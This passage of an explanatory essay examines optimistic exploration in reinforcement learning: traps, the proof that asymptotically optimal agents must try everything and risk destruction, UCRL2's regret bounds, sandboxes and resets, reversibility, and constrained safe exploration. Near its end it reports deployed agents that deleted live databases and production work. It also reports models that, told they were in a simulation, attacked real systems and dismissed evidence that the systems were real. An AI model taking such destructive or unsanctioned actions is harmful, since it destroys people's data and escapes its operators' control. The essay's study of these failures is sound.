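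Liaw and Plaut drew the inputs either from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 5 or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. Of 500,000 inputs, the most they used, about four would lie more than 10 from zero under the Gaussian distribution and about 32,000 under the Cauchy. The optimistic algorithm divided the inputs into bins and ran UCB1 in each.

| | Extreme inputs rare | Extreme inputs common |
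| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unfamiliar inputs harmless** | UCB1 does well | UCB1 does well |
| **Unfamiliar inputs harmful** | UCB1 does well | UCB1 does very badly |

In these tests, optimism failed only when unfamiliar situations were both harmful and common. The tests were small and synthetic, and the harm was very large losses rather than a trap. But they support the narrower claim that the danger of optimism depends on how strongly novelty and harm are correlated in the agent's environment.

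Liaw and Plaut also prove that a single careless choice can make expected regret infinite. This happens to any algorithm that always commits in the first round if the inputs have an infinite average distance from zero, as they do under the Cauchy distribution, and the reward function is the harmful one above with the distance multiplied by a constant. The result applies to any algorithm that commits without considering how unfamiliar the situation is, whether or not it is optimistic.

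Agents that receive a bonus for novelty can act as if they are attracted to danger. Amin and colleagues group such bonuses with optimistic methods when the agent adds them to its ordinary reward, although a bonus need not be an upper bound on anything. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes an agent that played Atari games with a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Once it could reliably collect all the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and moved in between laser gates. The paper's tentative explanation is that dangerous states are difficult to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience.

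But the same kind of bonus can also discourage an agent from dying. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a curiosity-driven game agent learns to avoid death only because restarting the level is "boring" to it. These observations are consistent, because staying alive next to a skull shows the agent something rare, and dying returns it to a familiar starting screen. Outside a game, death doesn't return the agent to a starting screen, so this protection disappears.

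Danger can also attract an agent because it lies near a high reward. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues designed a test environment called *Adventure Seeker* for *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In it, a player on a slope earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. An agent that expects the reward to keep rising beyond the edge can fall even if it doesn't seek novelty.

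### Learning about a danger without suffering it

The argument is weakest when an agent can learn about an action before trying it. If its model links untried actions to familiar ones, bad experience with one action can lower the upper bound on another's value. R-MAX has no such links because it counts tries of each state-action pair separately. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about actions before trying them. Their simulated rover, for example, could measure the height of terrain from a distance.

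Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between inputs, so the reward at one input limits what it can be at another. If that amount is 1 and an agent receives −3 for committing at an input of 4, it can infer that the reward for committing at 5 is at most −2. Even an optimistic agent would then abstain at 5, which gives a reward of 0, without first committing there.

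At an input of 50, the same observation is consistent with any reward up to 43. The only useful limit is the general maximum of 1, so the optimist commits. If the reward falls steadily with distance, as in the simulations, the optimist receives −49. Generalising from a known danger protects the agent near that danger, but the greatest harm may be much further away. The agent must also survive its first bad experience to generalise from it.

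Lipton and colleagues tried to teach agents to recognise danger from experience. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, alongside a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. To train the second network, they labelled states just before past catastrophes as dangerous and earlier states as safe. The agent subtracted a penalty proportional to the predicted danger from its value estimates.

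With this addition, the agents solved two simple environments, including *Adventure Seeker*, and did better in the Atari game *Seaquest*. Without it, the DQN fell off the slope at a constant rate however long it trained. Once a network has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the training data, and the network may forget the danger and repeat the mistake. The agents explored by ε-greedy, so the experiment tests how agents learn about danger, not optimism itself. It also depends on a detector that recognises each catastrophe and on agents that can start again afterwards, and a single robot learning about its own destruction has neither advantage.

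Designers can instead supply knowledge of the danger in advance. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions" and give prior knowledge as a common remedy. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started with neural networks that imitated error-free teachers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a simpler safeguard, in which a helicopter overrides its learned policy and gains altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know what they are. The designers of an agent that runs a power grid may not be able to list everything that could go wrong.

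An optimist ignores how unlikely a good outcome is, so a prior restrains it only by giving that outcome zero probability. The designer can change this by setting a threshold probability below which the agent drops a hypothesis. With a threshold of 5%, the optimist in the hall would stay out of a room that had a 1% chance of being good, but it would enter one that had a 6% chance, despite the 94% chance of being sealed inside.

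Agents that do weigh probabilities avoid this problem, but they need those probabilities to be roughly right. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested agents on two machines that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also had some chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started with that belief suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, while one that started out believing only 1% were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65%. The agent chose the action with the highest expected reward, so a bad prior was enough to cause the failure without any optimism.

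A prior can also be too cautious. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that avoid any action whose expected risk exceeds a set limit. When the limit was very low, the agents never tested some actions that might have been optimal, because they initially overestimated the risk and gathered no evidence to correct the estimate. But caution also helped them explore, because they mostly avoided the accidents that interrupted other agents and so saw much more of the environment in each episode.

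Neither experience nor caution solves the problem if everything the agent meets is unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that faces 1,000 rounds in which every input lies at a distance of 1,000. The reward for committing is either always 1 or always −999, and the agent can't find out which without committing. It loses 999 if it commits once by mistake, and 1,000 over the whole period if it always abstains when committing would have earned 1 each time. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds and the distance grow together, and conclude that the agent has no choice but to abstain every time.

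## Why any agent guaranteed to become optimal must try everything

An agent can enter a trap without being optimistic. An ε-greedy learner can do so by accident, and a Bayesian agent can do so because its prior was wrong. The danger may therefore come less from optimism than from the goal it serves. Designers often want a guarantee that an agent will eventually do as well as possible, even in an environment about which they know nothing. Cohen and colleagues proved that any agent with this guarantee must keep trying everything, however it chooses its actions, and that in a dangerous enough environment this ends in what they call destruction or incapacitation.

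### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

The usual definitions come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Lattimore and Hutter wanted to describe an agent that starts with no knowledge and eventually behaves optimally at any task, such as playing chess or mowing a lawn. The environment can be anything *computable*, meaning that a computer program could generate its responses. Each response may depend on the whole history, and the rules may change at any time.

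Let V\*(h) be the value of the best policy after a history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy after the same history. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the gap between them vanishes as the number of steps t grows:

V\*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to 0. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare. An agent that blunders on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 blunders in its first million steps, so it can meet the weak standard. It fails the strong one because the gap reopens at every blunder. UCB1 also meets the weak standard but not the strong one on bandit problems, because it never stops returning to the worse machines.

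Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's *current* state.

| What the agent does | Gap if the room is good | Gap if the room is sealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enters at once | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the hall forever | 0.4 | 0 |
| Looks, then enters only if the room is good | 0 | 0 |

An agent that locks itself in the sealed room still counts as optimal, and only an agent that never finds out what is inside falls short. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this standard is lenient towards traps, and regard the leniency as unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes cannot be undone.

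Even with this leniency, the strong standard is difficult to meet. In one environment, the action *up* always gives a reward of 0.5 and *down* always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent that never chooses at random must reach a step after which it makes no more long runs of *down*. Lattimore and Hutter construct a second environment that looks the same to this agent, but in which a long run of *down* after that step unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds this reward, and its value stays at least 0.25 below the best available.

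*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses that this proof applies only to deterministic agents. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops for good, so no environment can be designed to place its reward after the agent's last exploration. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used randomness in this way to build Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard in every computable environment, as long as it does not become ever more far-sighted.

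### The Try Everything lemma

The result by Cohen and colleagues needs one assumption about the true environment, which they call *No Heaven*. Under it, the agent's value never approaches 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost constantly over the period that counts toward its value. In the door example, the assumption holds if the room is sealed, since the hall gives a reward of only 0.6. It fails if the room is good and the agent enters.

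The *Try Everything* lemma applies to any situation that keeps recurring and that a computer program could recognise, and to any course of action, of any fixed length, that a program could specify. Under the No Heaven assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out that course of action in that situation infinitely often. The same holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent if the situation recurs on a positive fraction of all steps.

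The proof is easiest to follow in the hall example. Suppose the room really is sealed, and the agent sees this through the window and stays in the hall forever.

1. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, including the view through the window, until the agent enters the room. From then on it pays 1 on every step.
2. A program that can generate the real environment needs only a small addition to generate this one. It is therefore computable, and the guarantee covers it.
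3. While the agent stays out of the room, the two environments give it exactly the same observations and rewards. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and stays in the hall in the second one too.
4. In the second environment the best available value is 1, and the agent gets 0.6. The gap of 0.4 never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore enter the sealed room, even after looking through the window a thousand times. It may consider the second environment extremely unlikely, but the guarantee covers unlikely environments too.

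If the agent can repeat an action, the same reasoning applies to every repetition. An agent that has pulled a lever a thousand times without reward can't permanently stop pulling it, because some computable environment starts giving the maximum reward forever on pull 1,001. Cohen and colleagues extend the proof to longer sequences of actions by induction. An agent that repeatedly carries out all but the last step ignores an environment in which the last step brings the reward.

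This proof holds however the agent makes its decisions. Even an agent that computes no upper bounds must eventually act on favourable possibilities that it cannot exclude, much as an optimist does. For example, an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test whether a jump from high enough up would turn into flight. One author recalls wondering about this as a child, thinking it unlikely and never trying it, but being bothered by the idea of perhaps missing out on something enormous.

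### Destruction or incapacitation

The main theorem follows almost directly from the lemma. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation recurs forever in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent takes that course of action infinitely often. The probability that the event has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. If ε is 1%, this bound falls below 1% after 459 attempts. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

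The theorem covers any event, including the agent's own destruction. The exact definition of destruction doesn't matter. Cohen and colleagues suggest it could be whatever a person would judge to be destruction after seeing the agent's history on a computer terminal.

If destruction becomes inaccessible without having happened, they call the agent *incapacitated*. They reason that a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, normally has the power to destroy itself, so one that no longer does must have lost a lot of other power too. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient can use even a pen to kill themselves. But they accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. The label is a judgement about capable agents, not part of the mathematics. A warehouse robot would also fit the definition if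 its owners fenced off every hazard, even if it still did its job well.

"Inaccessible" also covers some cases in which the danger remains. Suppose that the risk of death is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The risk eventually falls below any positive minimum, so destruction may count as inaccessible, even though an agent that tries forever has a 58% chance of surviving.

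The theorem also does not specify when the disaster will happen. An agent that takes some risk with probability 1/t at step t makes only about 14 attempts in its first million steps. If each attempt has a 1% chance of killing it, the agent has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps and a 75% chance of surviving a trillion. An agent that explores this slowly is certain to die eventually, but its death may come long after any period its designers care about.

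Existing agents with such guarantees do take these risks. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and one based on posterior sampling, all try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. In a small simulated grid with traps, all three explored until they fell into one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) also notes that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

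### Does anyone need this guarantee?

In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post by one of the paper's authors, a reader objected that no real agent has to do well in every computable environment. The reader argued that the agent in the theorem has to allow for universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas people know that they won't, and can do well without exploring so exhaustively. The author replied that people are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

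Lattimore and Hutter had already raised similar doubts about their own standard. They proved that every deterministic, computable agent fails even the weak version in some computable environment. But the environment in the proof is designed to defeat one particular agent and is roughly as complex as that agent. They argue that the world is not generally so hostile, although it might be if it contained other learning agents. They also point out that people usually care about how an agent behaves fairly soon, not in the limit.

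The door example supports the objection. If the designer knows that the room is either good or sealed, and that a window shows which, then an agent can meet the strong standard without any danger by looking first. The lemma fails here because the designer has ruled out the deceptive environment used in its proof.

Optimism is at fault when there are only those two possibilities, because a safe way to become optimal exists and the optimist ignores it, entering without looking. But when the guarantee must cover every computable environment, the fault lies in the goal, since no safe way exists and even a cautious agent would have to enter to become optimal.

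However, the designer has to decide which possibilities to exclude before the agent has any evidence. It is easy to dismiss the possibility that a window shows a false view, but much harder to dismiss the possibility that an untested surgical technique works better than the standard one. Excluding that possibility could mean missing a real improvement, but the agent may otherwise have to operate to find out, because no other test is conclusive.

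### Weaker aims

The mildest change is to let the agent fall short of the optimum by a small amount ε. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that the agent AIQI meets this relaxed version of the strong standard, under an assumption about what its predictor can represent. AIQI predicts the long-run reward of each action without a model of the environment, and takes a random action at a constant rate.

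The tolerance offers little protection. An agent in the hall may stay there only if its tolerance is at least 0.4, the difference between the hall's reward and the maximum. Under Kim and Lee's theorem, an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 may take a random action on at most one step in 1,000. With three actions to choose from, an agent exploring at this rate would enter the room by accident about once in 3,000 steps. It would have about a 96% chance of entering within 10,000 steps, and a lower rate would only delay the accident.

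*Pareto optimality* is a far weaker aim. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the criterion can't help anyone choose between policies. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival forever after the two first act differently.

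A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its prior, and may at some point decide that further exploration is not worth it. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a shortcoming of AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments, and recommends adding a component that explores more. Cohen and colleagues think their theorem makes it reasonable for such an agent to stop exploring. Whether the agent stops too early or takes a fatal risk then depends on its prior.

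An agent can also choose the action with the best worst-case value across several possible worlds. Aryal and colleagues tested one such agent, an infra-Bayesian one, on machines with a possible loss of 1,000. It assigns ordinary probabilities to how often each machine pays, but none to whether the world is safe or risky, so it doesn't need a correct prior about the danger. In a fairly safe world, however, its regret was substantially higher than that of the ordinary Bayesian agents.

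In the online discussion, a reader suggested comparing an agent only with the best member of a limited class of algorithms, but noted that obvious choices, such as all fast algorithms, include one that happens to pick the right answer by luck. Cohen and colleagues instead propose that an agent should eventually do at least as well as a mentor. They know of no stronger guarantee for general computable environments that doesn't lead to destruction or incapacitation.

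### Heaven or Hell, and three ways out

Measuring an agent's performance from the start of its life counts the reward lost by entering a trap, but it makes a good guarantee impossible without further assumptions. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues, the learner has to choose blindly between lasting high reward (Heaven) and lasting low reward (Hell). Every learner is asymptotically optimal from the second step on, even one in Hell. But if performance is measured from the start and Hell gives a reward of 0, the best a learner can guarantee is half of Heaven's reward on average, by choosing at random. If only one of ten actions leads to Heaven, it can guarantee only a tenth.

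A safe alternative reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In the hall without a window, the best a learner can do is enter with probability 0.4 and otherwise never enter, which limits its expected regret to 0.24 whichever room it is. This regret doesn't shrink as the learner gives more weight to the future. If there is a window and the learner knows it shows the room accurately, looking first limits the regret to 0.1, and to 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99.

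Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem by assumption. The most common assumption is that the learner can recover from any error, because the environment is communicating or restarts periodically. They also include asymptotic optimality in this group, since past errors don't affect whether an agent meets it. If recovery is possible, optimism can be both safe and efficient, and the remaining question is how much harm each mistake does.

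A smaller body of work allows for catastrophes but gives the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid them. The learner may know from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic, or it may have a known safe policy to fall back on while it learns. Replies that rely on a good prior over environments also need knowledge from outside the learner's experience, though this knowledge is less explicit.

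The least common approach is to get outside help. The learner can ask a mentor what to do in an unfamiliar situation, so it can learn about a dangerous action without taking it. Plaut and colleagues chose this approach because some high-stakes systems, such as self-driving cars with backup drivers, already work alongside people. The mentor must be available when the learner asks and know enough to avoid the catastrophe.

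## The reply that losses are bounded where every state can be left

The usual defence of optimism is that the agent loses only the time it takes to recover from a mistake. In a communicating environment with rewards between 0 and 1, this means losing at most about D in reward, where D is the environment's diameter, and the agent can benefit from what it has learned for as long as it runs.

Auer and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem about UCRL2, the algorithm that plans with the most favourable model its data still allow.

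### The bound on UCRL2's regret

With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state, and log is the natural logarithm. The designer chooses δ, the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The bound holds in every communicating environment, from any starting state and for any T above 1. It measures loss against the best long-run average reward available, so it includes everything the agent loses while stuck in a bad state.

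The bound rises with S and A because the agent has more to learn, and with D because each mistake takes longer to undo. The defence works because, apart from the logarithm, the bound grows only with the square root of T. When the agent runs four times as long, the bound on its total loss about doubles and the bound on its loss per step about halves. Its average reward therefore approaches that of the best policy, even though it starts out knowing nothing about where its actions lead.

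This can take a very long time. Suppose that an environment has 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter D of 100, and that δ is 0.05. An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so a bound above T adds no information. UCRL2's bound stays above T for about the first 560 billion steps, or nearly 18 years at a thousand steps per second. If D is 200, it stays above T for about 2.3 trillion steps, slightly more than four times as long. With D at 100, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 64 trillion steps.

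These figures are for the worst case, and UCRL2 may learn much faster in a particular environment. Theorists have also improved the bound. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, proved that the regret of a UCRL2 variant grows with the square root of D instead of D. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, use a quantity that is never larger than D, the most an optimal agent can gain in total by starting in one state instead of another.

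Zamir and colleagues also reduced the number of steps an algorithm needs to reach the best possible rate. If that quantity is 100 in the example above, the formula for the previous best tractable algorithm gives about 10⁸⁴ steps, and theirs gives about 320 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But no algorithm can avoid the effect of the diameter altogether, because Auer and colleagues proved that in large enough environments, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in the worst case.

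### A way back from the sealed room

In the door example, suppose the bad room has a back exit, and getting from there to the hall takes exactly D steps with no reward. An optimist that enters loses 0.6 on the step through the door and on each of the D steps back, for a total of 0.6 × (D + 1).

| Steps to get back | Reward lost | Normalised loss at γ = 0.9 | Normalised loss at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
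| 10 | 6.6 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 60.6 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 600.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No way back | Grows forever | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the room is good, the agent gains 0.4 on every step it has left. Without discounting, entering therefore raises the agent's expected reward over T steps if p × 0.4T is more than (1 − p) × 0.6(D + 1), where p is the probability that the room is good. With D at 100, this takes about 1,360 steps if p is one in ten, and about 150 million if p is one in a million. The optimist ignores p, which was absurd when the room was sealed for good, but in a long enough life it loses little by doing so. Looking through the window first would still save it 60 in reward whenever the room is bad.

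As D grows, the agent needs more time to justify the risk. Without a way back, the agent loses 0.6T in a bad room. T then cancels out of the comparison, so entering is worthwhile only if p is above 0.6, however much time the agent has.

An exit also does little for an agent that discounts heavily. At a discount factor of 0.9, an exit that takes 100 steps to reach is no better than none, to two decimal places. The environment is still communicating, so the theorem about undiscounted reward applies, but the agent has lost nearly all of its discounted value.

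### When the diameter is infinite

If the environment contains a trap, D is infinite and the bound places no limit on losses. UCRL2 still runs, since it needs to know only the numbers of states and actions, and it gives no warning that the guarantee is lost. The agent can't detect the problem from its data in time either, because until it first goes through the door, its observations are the same whether the way back takes ten steps or doesn't exist.

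Zamir and colleagues note that without resets, regret can grow more slowly than T only under an extra assumption, such as a communicating environment. They also study regret measured from the agent's current state, which needs no such assumption but does not count the loss from entering a trap.

The defence needs slightly less than a finite diameter. Baumann and colleagues call a state *escapable* if the agent can get from it to the states where the best policy eventually settles. But UCRL2's proof requires a finite diameter, and an infinite one can cause problems even when nothing in the environment is dangerous.

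Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, studied environments whose description includes states the agent can never reach. Designers can easily include such states by accident. In the Atari game *Breakout*, a wall with a hole in the middle looks like a valid state, but a player who starts with a solid wall can't produce it. In a standard task where a car must drive up a hill, the usual description allows any combination of position and speed, including some the car could reach only by starting beyond the edge of the track.

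An optimistic agent expects the maximum reward in an unreachable state, and because its margin of error never shrinks to zero, it also assumes a small chance of getting there. When it compares long-run average rewards, it ranks even a tiny chance of earning the maximum reward forever above any ordinary policy. It therefore keeps trying to reach the state, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

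Fruit and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated taxi problem with 500 states, 100 of which are unreachable. The regret of their optimistic baseline grew linearly, while their algorithm, TUCRL, learned normally. When they removed the 100 unreachable states, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

TUCRL records the states it has visited. If it has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/SA) times by step t, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and the action has never led to an unvisited state, TUCRL treats such a transition as impossible. With 20 states and 4 actions, the limit at step 800,000 is about 100 tries. Because the limit rises with t, TUCRL later explores these actions again for a while, at increasingly long intervals. Its regret grows with the square root of time, like UCRL2's, and depends on the diameter of only the part of the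 environment the agent can move around in.

The repeated checks are unavoidable, because an algorithm can't tell an impossible transition from a very unlikely one, however many attempts fail. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a better state with probability ε, which may be zero. Fruit and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns reasonably fast whenever ε is positive, its regret can't stay logarithmic when ε is zero.

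TUCRL doesn't solve the problem of traps. Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent starts in a part of the environment where it can get from any state to any other. In the version that allows several separate parts, this part has to include everything the agent can reach from the start. A hall with a door to a room the agent can't leave violates the assumption. TUCRL would enter the room, because it limits optimism only about places the agent has repeatedly failed to reach, and the agent has never tried the door.

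### Resets and simulators

Designers can add a way back by resetting the agent. If someone returns it to the hall after every 100 steps, it loses at most 60 in reward by entering the sealed room, even if the door locks behind it. Fruit and colleagues point out that tasks with resets, including Atari games and the taxi problem, satisfy their assumption. Any damage the agent does in a simulator is also not real.

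Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how much resets matter. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent has to get past a region that pulls it inwards more strongly than it can push back. They enlarged this region in stages by raising a danger setting, while keeping a safe route open. An agent learning without resets got permanently stuck in none of the test runs at a danger setting of zero, 63% at a quarter of the maximum, 85% at half and 93% at the maximum. Agents with resets did not get stuck.

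To rule out the possibility that the larger region had only made the task harder, Shaik and Venkataraman built a version of the same size and shape whose pull was only 80% of the agent's own strength. The methods without resets never got permanently stuck there. They made the same comparison with a robot arm that pushes objects near the edge of a table. Without resets, the share of runs with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the targets moved closer to the edge. Adding a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, reduced this share to zero, even though objects left the table just as often.

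The agents in these experiments used standard learning algorithms instead of UCRL2, so the results are evidence about the recovery assumption more than about optimism. In a walking task, the resets also came before the robot's joints failed, so the agents with resets partly avoided the danger instead of recovering from it. Still, the comparison supports the defence's central claim that the same mistakes do far less damage when the agent can leave the bad state.

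### Training with resets and acting without them

Developers now train most language-model agents in environments they can discard. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes executable sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run code, as the default training ground for such agents. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, gives every trial a fresh sandbox. The training process in *Sandman* (2026) extracts the agent's changes to the code, tests them in a second sandbox and releases both sandboxes.

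This happens on a large scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, one unit of which serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. An agent's changes to files last while its sandbox runs, so the agent can ruin a single attempt, but the next attempt starts from a clean copy. The AI company Anthropic also trains and evaluates its models mostly in sandboxes isolated from its production systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

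*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such agents, makes this separation a firm rule. It warns that an agent exploring on a live website may "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." The guide allows irreversible actions only on the live system after training, and requires a person to confirm the risky ones.

The agent thus first faces permanent consequences in use. If its training was good enough, it no longer has to explore by then and can apply what it learned. But this works only if the sandbox contained the same dangers and the training penalised them. If deleting a test database is penalised only as a failed attempt, about the same as a typing error that breaks the program, the agent has no reason to treat the two differently later.

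Some deployed agents have made mistakes of this kind. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work after an agent gained access to a production server. Neither case establishes that training with resets caused the mistake, since an agent can confuse two databases for many reasons.

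A supposed sandbox may also not be isolated from the real world. Anthropic found that models told they were in a simulation attacked real computer systems, and tended to interpret evidence that the systems were real as part of the simulation.

### Harm that remains after the agent gets back

The diameter measures only the time it takes to get from one state to another, so it doesn't reflect any harm the agent does on the way. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn and one that knocks over a pedestrian may both be back at the depot in ten steps.

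The designer can count the injury as a negative reward, but this weakens the guarantee. As Auer and colleagues note, the bound scales with the range of possible rewards. If the reward for a step can range from −1,000,000 to 1, the bound is 1,000,001 times as large as it is for rewards between 0 and 1. It still guarantees that average losses shrink in the long run but permits many injuries before then.

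The diameter also depends on what the designer counts as part of the state. If the state is only the robot's position, the robot can always return to the depot. If the state also includes whether the pedestrian has suffered a lasting injury, no policy leads back to the state before the accident, and D is infinite. A finite diameter may therefore mean only that the designer left permanent damage out of the state.

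*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) encounters the same difficulty in classifying software agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them. It counts an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An agent can delete a message it posted by mistake, but people who have read it still know what it said. Restoring an earlier state can also do new damage. In one database experiment, removing a table that an agent had created erased a row that someone else had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

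Their draft ratings put 115 of 536 software tools in the least reversible class. These ratings are uncertain, since an AI-assisted reviewer checked 148 of them and agreed with only 75. But he rated 67 of the remaining tools as less reversible than the draft did, and only six as more reversible. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see the result and who could restore the earlier state. An agent can't learn either of these from how quickly it gets back to where it was.

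## Optimism about reward combined with pessimism about safety

A designer who worries about lasting harm can measure it separately from reward and make the agent optimistic about reward but pessimistic about safety. The agent then still tries new actions because they might yield high reward, but only if they would be safe enough under the worst assumptions consistent with its data.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

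The usual formal model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, in which every step brings a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures harm, such as a collision, and the designer sets a budget τ for it. The agent's task is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and V_c(π) is its expected total cost. Some researchers use a safety score that must stay above a threshold instead, which amounts to the same thing with the signs reversed. If harm were just a negative reward, a large enough gain could outweigh it. In a CMDP, no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the budget.

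A learning agent doesn't know V_r and V_c exactly, so it estimates a range for each. Under the combined rule, it chooses the policy with the highest upper bound on reward among those whose upper bound on cost is within the budget. Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 0.2 collisions per day and three possible routes.

| Route | Deliveries per day | Collisions per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual route | 5 to 6 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
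| Through the park | 4 to 8 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Past the station | 6 to 12 | 0.05 to 0.40 |

An ordinary optimist takes the station route because it might make 12 deliveries there. A robot that follows the combined rule and must commit to one route goes through the park, because the station route might cause 0.4 collisions per day, which is over the budget, and the park might allow more deliveries than the usual route. The station route may still be safe and the best of the three, so the robot needs a way to find out without taking an unacceptable risk.

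### Growing a set of safe states

One way is to rely on similarity, since places close to a safe place are often safe too. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this for bandit problems. It starts from a few options that the designer knows to be safe and cautiously tries others like them. Engineers have used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor drone. But SafeOpt doesn't check whether a robot can get to a place and back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to cover this.

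In SafeMDP, every state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must avoid states whose value is below a threshold. The agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe, apart from the small set it starts in. It assumes that the safety value changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between states. Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. The agent uses its measurements so far to compute a range for the safety value of each state.
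2. It counts a state as safe if a safe state nearby has such a high lower bound that the value can't fall below the threshold over the distance between them.
3. It drops any state that it can't reach in one step from its current safe set, or from which it couldn't return through safe states.
4. It looks for safe states where a favourable measurement would prove further states safe. It travels to the most uncertain of these along a safe path and takes a measurement.

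The new measurement narrows the ranges, so the next round may start with a larger safe set. Step 2 is pessimistic because it uses lower bounds, and step 4 is optimistic because it uses upper bounds. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state or gets stuck, and eventually explores everything it can safely reach in this way. Step 3 would have kept Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover out of the crater, since the rover could drive down the slope but not back up.

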